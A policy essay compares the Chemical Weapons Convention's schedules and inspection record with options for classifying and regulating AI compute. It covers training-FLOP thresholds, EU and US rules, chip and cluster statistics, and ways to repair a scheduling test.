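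Within each pool, the score had little or no effect on which sites the system chose. In pool A, sites scoring below 10 made up 14% of those available for 2022 but 25% of those selected. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 37% of those available and only 42% of those selected. The pattern was the same the year before.

The formula may explain why, although the 2023 review does not say so. Half of a site's chance of selection depends on geography, and each country receives geographical points equal to one plus half the square root of its number of sites in the pool. A country with four sites gets two points, or half a point per site. A country with 400 sites gets 11 points, or less than 0.03 per site. In this half of the calculation, a site in the country with four sites has about 18 times the weight of a site in the country with 400, regardless of what either site makes.

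The OPCW adds to the problem by filling pool A with the top third of each country's plants, so a country whose plants all score low still contributes some. Governments wanted inspections to be spread fairly among countries and aimed at the most dangerous plants, but these goals conflict when most of the relevant plants are in a few countries.

### What routine inspections can and cannot catch

Whether the light tier works depends on what it is for. An inspector at a phosgene plant is there to check the plant's declaration and make sure it isn't secretly producing sarin. Inspectors at Schedule 2 sites must also look for diversion, but the inspector at the phosgene plant has no specific mandate to find out whether the phosgene went into shells.

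A producer must declare why it made the chemical, which provides an indirect check. An inspector who noticed deliveries to an artillery depot could report that they did not match the declared purpose. But the best evidence of such deliveries would be sales records, which the inspector can see only if the host government agrees.

The system has a fairly clean record when judged by its own aims. The OPCW reported no uncertainties from its 200 inspections in 2024, which covered all the categories. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three visits were to plants that turned out not to be open to inspection, because of errors in the declarations. These results suggest that inspections are good at correcting declarations. They are weaker evidence that no one is cheating, because a violator would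 be unlikely to use a declared site, and inspectors took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 inspections.

Trade records are worse. In the 2023 declarations, 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members exceeded the declaration threshold, and for 567 of them, or 70%, the two governments' figures did not match. Many of these mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves one country in December and reaches another in January. But with so many of them, a diverted cargo would not stand out.

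The war in Ukraine provides the most direct evidence on the limits of Schedule 3. In May 2024, the US State Department announced that Russian forces had used chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Chloropicrin is a Schedule 3 chemical that farmers use to fumigate soil and armies used as a lung irritant in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russia was using it widely. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

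The OPCW has not attributed any use of chloropicrin to Russia. By March 2026, it had made three technical assistance visits at Ukraine's request, and the samples from those visits contained the tear gas CS. The Convention forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare.

If the chloropicrin reports are accurate, Russia breached the general ban on chemical weapons, but Schedule 3 inspectors did not necessarily miss anything they were supposed to find. Russia could have drawn on legal civilian production, and the amounts needed for grenades might be too small to move a large producer into the next reporting band.

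The reports do show a drawback of putting a proven war gas on the lightest list, because no routine check tests for the misuse that is most likely given its history. But Schedule 2 status probably would not have prevented the attacks, since a state willing to use a banned weapon openly on a battlefield is not relying on secrecy at its chemical plants. Inspectors would have gained a mandate to look for diversion and better access to records, but the government suspected of diverting the chemical would have been hosting them.

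Routine inspections also cannot find very small quantities. In February 2026, five European governments said that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had died from poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin originally from a South American frog. According to the OPCW, it is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, and chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s. It is not on any schedule, although using it to kill is still a chemical weapons offence. Listing it would not reveal the few milligrams that a poisoner needs. Even for Schedule 1 chemicals, laboratories do not have to declare production below 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

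Secret state programmes are even harder to find through visits to declared sites. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave an incomplete account of its weapons. The OPCW set up a special team to investigate the gaps, and Syria eventually amended its declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production plant, four research facilities and six warfare agents. Under a separate mandate, inspectors could enter every room at two Syrian research sites. In 2018, they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them, which Syria had still not explained by the end of 2024. These discoveries took sustained pressure and wide access, which a one-day visit to a plant that makes pesticide ingredients does not provide.

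The treaty provides for challenge inspections to address suspicions of that kind. The OPCW received no request for one in 2024, and its Director-General mentioned no challenge inspection in a March 2026 account of open cases, so there still seems to have been none in the treaty's history.

This is hard to interpret. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some violations, but governments may also avoid requesting one because they fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. In the cases open in 2026, they used milder procedures. Ukraine asked for technical help. Governments exchanged questions and answers through the OPCW's Executive Council about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war. The Director-General told the Council that his staff had no authority to investigate in Sudan on their own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do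 so.

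## What makes some AI compute more dangerous than the rest?

The Convention's danger criteria begin with the chemical itself. A chemist can establish how toxic sarin is without knowing who owns it or why. An accelerator has no comparable property, because it performs the same kind of arithmetic whether the result is a spam filter or a system that helps somebody attack a power grid. Anyone sorting AI compute by weapons relevance therefore has to measure something else, and proposals and laws offer four candidates.

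| Candidate | What it measures | How an inspector could observe it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications | The speed, memory and connections of one device | Read the data sheet and test a sample | How many chips the owner has, and what they run |
| Compute in one place | The most work a site could do in a given time | Count the chips, or estimate from the site's power supply | What the site does, and jobs spread over several sites |
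| Training FLOP | The work that went into one model | Compare the operator's records with chip-hours and model size | Better algorithms, and work done after training |
| Workload or operator | What the machines are doing, and for whom | Cloud company records, software on the chip, tests of the model | Changes between checks, and the operator's intentions |

### What inspectors could see

Specifications are the easiest to check because every unit of a given chip model shares them. But the usual figure, operations per second, leaves out the time chips spend fetching weights from memory and passing results to one another, which is much of the total when a finished model answers a question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has built an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running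 AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by operations per second alone grew 2.6-fold. A register kept in H100-equivalents would have shown only the smaller increase.

The compute at one site is harder to hide, and outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI, which has no inspection powers, put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a site's capacity is only a loose guide to the size of any one task, because a cloud company's biggest site may be running unrelated jobs for thousands of customers, and a developer can rent chips at several sites.

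The total compute used to train a model has to be calculated from records, but two separate sets of records should give about the same total. One method multiplies the hours that the chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they achieved. The other, for language models, counts about six operations (FLOP) per parameter (in effect, each weight) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives official examples of both. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another model, trained for 370,000 hours of H100 time, used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at roughly half their top speed.

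*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends requiring both calculations. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. A developer who wanted to understate a run's compute tenfold would have to falsify both sets of records consistently.

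Undeclared runs are a harder problem, for which the study suggests tracking who owns large clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform better than their declared compute would explain. It concludes that comprehensive checking probably isn't feasible without new laws or international agreements.

Workload comes closest to the Convention's general purpose criterion, because it concerns how somebody uses the item. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) discuss software built into chips that could save snapshots of a model's weights, or report whether a run had passed a compute limit, without recording the training data. They treat the technology as unproven and expect companies to object even if it exposes no private information. Cloud companies could report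 an operator's identity more easily, since they already bill by the chip-hour. Neither kind of record reveals purpose. For example, training a model to find software flaws looks the same whether people will use it to repair the flaws or to exploit them.

### Why training compute became the proxy

Regulators settled on training FLOP because of scaling laws, research results that describe how a model's errors fall fairly smoothly as developers increase its training compute, training data and number of parameters together. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models in which models from larger training runs predicted text more accurately. Meanwhile, developers kept making their training runs larger.

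The link to practical abilities was always rougher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Whether scoring causes the jumps may not matter much to a regulator, since a cyberattack that nearly works has very different consequences from one that works.

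Unpredictable jumps in models' abilities made compute more attractive as a trigger for scrutiny. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers have committed their resources and settled on a configuration between a few days and two weeks before the main run begins. Tests of ability have to wait until the model exists, have no agreed standard, and are difficult for outsiders to repeat. Large runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold spares university laboratories and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* nevertheless recommends compute only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

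### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that it considers equally capable.

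The presumption is still in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that the EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August. It may evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

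Few people defend the number itself. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it reflected the technology of 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶.

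In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's governor vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Two later state laws, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also use 10²⁶ operations to define the models they cover.

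European law also takes account of how widely people use a model. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* explains that the AI Act treats systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach, because a bias in a widely used model affects more people. Wide use can therefore help move a model into the Act's stricter class, whereas under the Convention a large market can help move a chemical onto a lighter schedule.

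### Cheaper training and cheaper use

Estimates differ widely on how fast better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for about 60-fold a year. The discussion beneath it includes estimates of 16-fold to 26-fold a year at some levels of ability, and an acknowledgement that the data leave out proprietary models whose training compute is not well known outside the companies.

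How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends heavily on which rate is right. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.5-fold a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP will take 10²⁴ after about two and a half years. At 16-fold a year, the same drop takes ten months, and at 60-fold, seven. At the lowest rate, negotiators could write a threshold into a treaty and revisit it every couple of years. At the higher rates, the threshold could be out of date before enough states had ratified the treaty.

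The price of using AI is a separate quantity and is better documented. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. At those prices, $1,000 would have bought about 3,300 answers in January 2025 and 2.5 million from the newer model.

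That figure can't be used to measure training efficiency, because prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition and, in some cases, investors' willingness to cover losses. A developer may even spend more on training to produce a small model that costs little to run, which lowers the price of use while raising the training total. The price does affect access, since someone with a modest budget can now put a great deal of work through a model that somebody else trained.

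Some of that work doesn't need a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely downloadable models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that lag holds, an ability that first appears in a large, visible cluster will be running within about a year on gaming computers, which a register of data centres would not cover.

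Erben and colleagues want to raise the European threshold, though they acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. They would use the threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, so that a regulator with limited staff can learn what is coming. For that purpose, it must rise as the most advanced models are trained with more compute.

An arms control treaty needs a threshold tied to fixed harms. The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies chemicals by how close they are to a fixed set of harms, and thiodiglycol remained just as useful for making mustard gas after chemists invented deadlier agents. Suppose a treaty banned AI models that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The compute needed to train one would fall every year, and a threshold that rose with the frontier would exempt such models from scrutiny even though they were still just as dangerous.

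### Compute spent after training

A training total also leaves out the compute a model uses after training. Since September 2024 developers have released reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate work before they answer. The best scores on Epoch AI's capability index have since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way. Some of the gap comes from the extra training that developers give reasoning models. Still, a user who pays for more working time can often get better results from the same weights without changing the training total.

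Inference can also be dangerous, which weakens the case for inspecting only training. A cluster that has never trained a model can run thousands of copies of a capable one in parallel, for instance to search for weaknesses in many computer networks at once. That cluster would score zero on a measure of training FLOP.

The boundary between training and inference is also blurring. AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so more than 99% of its compute went to what is usually called inference. Erben and colleagues would count all of it as training, because the moves depended on the model's current state. Language model developers are beginning to use similar methods, and an inspector who looked only at the type of calculation could mistake such a training run for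 a model serving customers.

### Borrowed ability and narrow models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Erben and colleagues describe a related technique, in which researchers fine-tuned small models on specially prepared synthetic data, which other models generate. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics, after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Until then, scoring 80% on that test had taken about 34 billion parameters. Small models still seem to lack the larger ones' flexibility across subjects, so the student may match the teacher only on the tasks it has practised, but those could include dangerous ones.

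Accounting rules differ on when to include the compute used to generate a model's training data. The AI Act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic data towards the model's total. Erben and colleagues would count a teacher model's compute when it produces signals tailored to one student model, but not when it produces a standard dataset that anyone could reuse. Both approaches are defensible, and they could put the same model on different sides of a threshold.

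The proxy works worst for specialised systems, because they may never come near a threshold. In the clearest example, researchers took MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, and reversed its goal so that it searched for the most toxic compounds instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be as deadly or deadlier. The researchers did not have to make any of the molecules to get these predictions. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would not catch such a program, and even the revoked American threshold for biological models might not have caught a comparable one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that some fields may need too little compute for any compute threshold to be practical.

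The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, cited by PPC Land, says European rules for general-purpose models don't apply to a model trained for a narrow task, even if it exceeds the relevant compute threshold.

Training FLOP is still a reasonable warning that new general abilities are about to appear. The companies that reach them first have generally used very large amounts of compute, and Erben and colleagues found no sign that developers had stopped scaling up. But training FLOP is a poor guide to who will have the same abilities two years later, and it is close to useless for a narrow model built to do one harmful thing.

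### Is a cluster the final stage?

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts a precursor on Schedule 1 if it is used in the last stage of making a Schedule 1 agent. By that test, a large linked cluster looks more dangerous than a single chip. Someone who has one accelerator and wants to train a frontier model must get thousands more, house and cool them, connect them and get them working together. In a finished cluster this work is already done, and an operator with the data and software could start a training run the same day.

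However, chlorosarin has almost no use except making sarin, whereas the same cluster is one step away from a translation service, a weather forecast and a cyberweapon. Being at the last stage shows how quickly a violation could happen, but it is hardly evidence that anyone intends one. A chemical's place in the manufacturing process also follows from its structure, which its owner can't change without making a different chemical, but engineers can link chips into a cluster or split one up, and a customer can rent one for a week.

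The last stage may not need a large cluster either. Developers build a model in two phases: pre-training on a large amount of general data, then much shorter post-training that shapes what the model does. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form of post-training for Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the pre-training total. A hundred H100s at full speed could do that in about 40 days. Post-training is growing, and took around 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, but it remains smaller than pre-training. Read literally, the final-stage test therefore identifies a capable pre-trained model together with a modest number of chips. Anyone can download the model, which is the most important ingredient, if its developer has published the weights.

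A cluster is more like a chemical plant than a chemical. It isn't used up in production, it can make many products, and the danger depends on what its operator decides to make. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare chips with precursors, so the comparison with plants is an inference from the Chemical Weapons Convention's own rules, which limit the size of reaction vessels for Schedule 1 chemicals and score plants that make unlisted chemicals. The scoring system gives lower scores to the very largest plants, presumably because they are hard to convert. A cluster stays as versatile as it grows, so scores under a similar formula for data centres would have to keep rising with size.

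### How much of the danger is in the chip?

Some AI compute is more dangerous than the rest. Training a frontier model on ordinary office processors would be hopelessly slow, and chips with poor connections are hard to combine. But accelerators differ mostly in degree, and a register can express those differences in H100-equivalents, with some correction for memory and connections. Chemicals can't be converted into a common unit in this way, because no practical quantity of ink solvent will do what a few litres of sarin would. That is why the Chemical Weapons Convention can indicate so much about danger simply by naming a substance.

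The weapons relevance of AI compute therefore depends mainly on how much of it an operator has and how the operator uses it. The number of linked chips and the time they run limit what an operator could train or how many copies of a model it could run. Within that limit, the danger depends on the software, the data and any existing model the operator starts from. Inspectors can count chips fairly well but are much less able to see how operators use them. A tier system based on danger would place most duties on sites and their operators, and would use chip specifications mainly to decide which devices to count and at what rate.

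## What happens if the Convention's test is applied to AI chips as written?

Negotiators who used the Convention's guidelines for an AI treaty would have to judge how dangerous each listed item is and how large its legitimate trade is. For accelerators, trade is much easier to measure than danger, because most sellers report revenue to investors, and outsiders can use those figures to estimate how many chips were sold.

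### How commercial AI compute is

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million of those H100-equivalents were in operation, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 7.7 million physical accelerators sold in the first nine months of 2025. These totals exclude gaming cards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI work.

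The market has kept growing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the group's research, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of the computing power the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

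The best-known AI developers use less of this than their prominence suggests. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
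| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is between 38% and 51% of the computing power then in operation. Smaller developers, other cloud customers and recommender systems use much of the rest. Recommender systems, which pick posts and advertisements for each user, took about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, by outside estimates. The leading developers' share may rise quickly. In an illustrative calculation by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the industry, and have about 80% within five years.

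Fewer figures are available for training and inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving its roughly one billion users. If all five developers did the same, their research and development would have used roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's operating AI compute. Final training runs would have used less, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

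The military share is not publicly known, because armed forces don't publish how many accelerators they run and some of what they use belongs to commercial cloud companies. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about the size of the entire US defence budget, so military purchases are very likely a small part of the total.

### Many users, few owners

Ownership and production are more concentrated for AI compute than for bulk chemicals. Schedule 3 chemicals come from hundreds of sites and are traded among more than a hundred countries. Accelerators also serve the whole economy, but five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone has about a quarter of the world total.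 Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of all the computing power sold, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips.

AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

AI compute is less concentrated by site than by owner. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported a July count of more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, that together held about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The rest is in smaller sites, or in large ones that the count missed.

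An inspectorate could therefore reach most of the supply of accelerators through a few dozen companies, however many people use the chips. Since the Convention's trade criterion mostly measures how burdensome controls would be, a big market is a weaker reason for light supervision of AI chips than of phosgene.

### Six items, step by step

The classification below is the author's own exercise, and no treaty body has ruled on any of these items. It assumes that a treaty bans training a certain class of dangerous model and that training one takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in European law.

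The first step is to judge danger by how close the item would bring someone to building the forbidden model. The second is to judge the size of the item's legitimate market. The third is to start at Schedule 1 and move down until an entry fits. The OPCW text implies this order, since Schedule 3 includes only chemicals "not listed in other Schedules". The criterion about past use as a weapon does not apply because a hypothetical treaty has no past violations.

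In the table, each data-centre chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the figure for Nvidia's B200 and B300, which made up most of Nvidia's sales in late 2025. The classified cluster's size of 10,000 chips is arbitrary. Real runs would take longer than the times shown, which are for chips running constantly at top speed.

| Item | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | Legitimate market | Result as written |
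|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | About 0.33 | About 1,000 years | Tens of millions a year | Schedule 3 or none |
| Eight-accelerator server | 20 | 16 years | Very large | Schedule 3 |
| 1,000-chip commercial cluster | 2,500 | 46 days | Large | Schedule 3 |
| 100,000-chip training campus | 250,000 | 11 hours | Few sites, mass-market chips | Schedule 3 by chip, Schedule 2 by site |
| Classified government cluster | 25,000 | Under 5 days | No commercial customers | Schedule 1 at most |
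| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | None | Cannot train a model | A few dozen a year | Schedule 2 |

A gaming GPU is the easiest case. It could never train the forbidden model alone, so at most it "might" contribute, and its market is enormous. Both facts point to Schedule 3, though negotiators might equally leave it off the lists, as they did with chlorine.

The eight-accelerator server is too slow to train the model in a useful time, but it could run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. It needed no human input, and each attack cost about $1,000. The owner of one server, whose chips cost around $300,000, could presumably afford many such attempts. The server might belong in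 Schedule 2 based on its danger, since that schedule asks whether an item "could" enable harm, but the size of the market rules that out. The accelerators sold in the first nine months of 2025 would have filled about 960,000 servers of this size.

The literal test starts to look perverse when applied to the 1,000-chip cluster, which it puts on Schedule 3 with the gaming card. The cluster's chips cost about $37 million, and it could train the forbidden model in seven weeks, so it resembles a last-stage precursor. But Schedule 1 is for items with "little or no use" in lawful work, and companies rent out clusters like this every day. Schedule 2 excludes items that industry produces in large commercial quantities, as it does these chips.

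The training campus's schedule depends on whether negotiators list chips or sites. If they list chips, the campus is a large collection of Schedule 3 items. If they list sites, it is rare enough for Schedule 2. It would have been the largest AI site in the world by computing power in spring 2025, when the record was 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. It can't go on Schedule 1 either way, because such sites have extensive commercial use. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which didn't have enough capacity to meet customer demand.

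The classified cluster is the only candidate for Schedule 1. Its secrecy doesn't affect the danger half of the test, because the Convention's last-stage criterion applies whether that stage takes place "in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere". Its lack of commercial customers isn't enough to satisfy the other half, which covers all purposes the treaty does not prohibit, including non-commercial ones. A government could lawfully run weather models, logistics or codebreaking on the cluster unless the treaty banned secret or military computing as such. Without such a ban, the cluster would move to a lower schedule too, leaving Schedule 1 empty.

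The last item, an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, is a tool that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all EUV machines and sells a few dozen a year to a handful of chipmakers, for well over $100 million each. The machine is two stages away from the forbidden model, because it makes the chips that train the model. Distance alone would suggest Schedule 3, which covers ingredients of precursors.

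The importance of EUV machines to making AI chips favors a stricter schedule. Huawei has to make its Ascend accelerators without them, and Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia sold 2.4 million. Huawei has other handicaps, so the lack of EUV machines explains only part of this 18-fold gap, but the machines clearly matter. They also print chips for phones and laptops, which keeps them off Schedule 1. They fit Schedule 2 better than anything else on this list because they are important to production, have lawful uses and trade in small numbers. The fit is loose, though, because the Convention's schedules contain only chemicals, not equipment.

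Unlike sarin, the chips that matter most for training are among their industry's best sellers. Every mass-market accelerator would therefore go on the lightest schedule, however its owner uses it, and the strictest schedule would have one doubtful entry. A training cluster would be supervised less closely than a machine that cannot train anything.

### Gaming cards overlap with data-centre chips

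A list written by speed could not place strict duties on fast data-centre chips and none on gaming cards, because the two groups' speeds overlap too much. The table shows what one chip of each type is worth in H100-equivalents. The figures are calculated from Epoch AI's sales data, except for the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, whose figure comes from Nvidia's published specifications.

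| Chip | Made for | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Data centres in China | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v5e | Google's data centres | 0.20 |
| Nvidia A100 | Data centres | 0.32 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 | Gaming PCs | About 0.33 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Data centres | 0.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | Data centres | 2.5 |

The gaming card's speed is within a factor of three of the H100's and a factor of eight of the B200's. Its speed halves for arithmetic that keeps more precision when adding up results, but it would still be faster than the H20. A speed limit of 0.3 H100-equivalents would bring millions of gamers under the strict schedule while exempting the H20. That is the wrong way round for anyone worried about large models, because the H20 has four times the gaming card's memory and much faster links to other chips. Raising the limit to 1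 would exempt the gaming card, but it would also exempt the A100, which data centres bought in the hundreds of thousands.

Price makes the overlap harder to deal with. The RTX 4090 went on sale at $1,599, and Epoch AI puts an H100 at about $25,000. By rated performance, 3,000 gaming cards match 1,000 H100s for less than a fifth of the cost. But they would train a large model badly, because each card holds little of the model and the cards exchange results slowly. They are better suited to running many copies of a smaller model, where each card can work alone.

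A list that also set limits for memory and connection speed would better separate gaming cards from data-centre chips. But manufacturers could still change which side of the limits a product falls on by adding memory to a gaming card or trimming a data-centre chip. Phosgene has a fixed chemical structure, so a chemist can't alter it slightly to keep it off a schedule.

### Three ways to repair the test

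To repair the test, negotiators could list sites or quantities of chips instead of products, let danger override trade above some level, or measure how widespread an item is by counting its owners. The table shows where each repair would put the six items, using illustrative dividing lines. Under the first repair, a site enters the middle schedule at 1,000 H100-equivalents and the top one at 100,000. Under the second, anything able to perform 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days goes in the top schedule.

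| Item | As written | List sites by size | Danger overrides trade | Count owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | Lightest or none | None | Lightest or none | Lightest or none |
| Eight-accelerator server | Lightest | None | Lightest | Middle |
| 1,000-chip cluster | Lightest | Middle | Top | Middle |
| 100,000-chip campus | Lightest or middle | Top | Top | Middle |
| Classified cluster | Top at most | Middle | Top | Middle |
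| EUV machine | Middle | Needs its own entry | Middle | Middle |

**Listing sites** best separates the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. It keeps small buyers out of the system and has some basis in the Convention's own limits on weight and vessel size. But the Convention puts a chemical on a schedule before it applies quantity limits. If sites were listed, quantity would decide the schedule, so a chip's status would depend on where it was held. An accelerator would be under the strictest rules on a campus and under none once its owner sold it to a small firm.

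Operators could also stay below a threshold by splitting their chips across sites. A hundred sites with 400 chips each would together hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the top schedule, but each site would fall under only the middle one. With 390 chips each, every site would be below 1,000 H100-equivalents and fall under no schedule. A rule that adds together all the sites under one owner would cover the simplest case, but a developer who rents from several owners would require a separate rule.

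The cutoffs between schedules would also go out of date. The record for the largest site went from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. If negotiators had set the top schedule's cutoff in 2024 to cover only record-breaking sites, ordinary sites would have filled that schedule while countries were still ratifying the agreement. Raising the cutoff to keep up would create the same problem as raising a FLOP threshold.

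**Letting danger override trade** protects best against the worst case, since no amount of commercial use could move a highly dangerous item to a lower schedule. It has a partial precedent in thiodiglycol, which negotiators kept on Schedule 2 although industry used it in considerable quantities. But it is hard to decide when the override applies. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the 90-day test in the table would put an ordinary 1,000-chip cluster under the same regime as sarin. Schedule 1 rules tightly limit how much a country may hold, which no government would accept for machines that run its banks and hospitals. The top schedule would therefore need milder duties, and would then resemble Schedule 1 mostly in name.

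An override that named chip models would be worse. Nvidia sold about 347,000 B200s in one quarter of 2025, and the top schedule's duties would apply to every one, even a chip in a small office. By comparison, the OPCW manages about 200 industry inspections a year. An override is workable only if it applies to large installations, which makes it a stricter version of the first repair.

States would also fight over where to set the override. The United States has 72% of the compute on its territory, so it would bear most of the duties and have good reason to argue for a high level, much as France and Germany did over the European threshold.

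**Counting owners** fits the purpose of the trade criterion best, because it comes closer to measuring the burden of inspection. It also separates gaming cards from data-centre chips far better than speed does. Gaming cards have tens of millions of owners, while Nvidia's top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's summary of the company's disclosures. By this measure a B200 is a specialist product and moves up to the middle schedule.

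The burden would fall on small owners, who would take on duties that only make sense for large ones. A university with one server would file the same forms as Google unless the treaty added a declaration threshold. But a treaty that covered only the five largest owners would miss a lot of computing power. Companies outside the top five, some of them also large, held 29% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. A month-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs roughly 3,900 H100s at full speed, so in theory those companies had enough for about 1,500 such runs at once.

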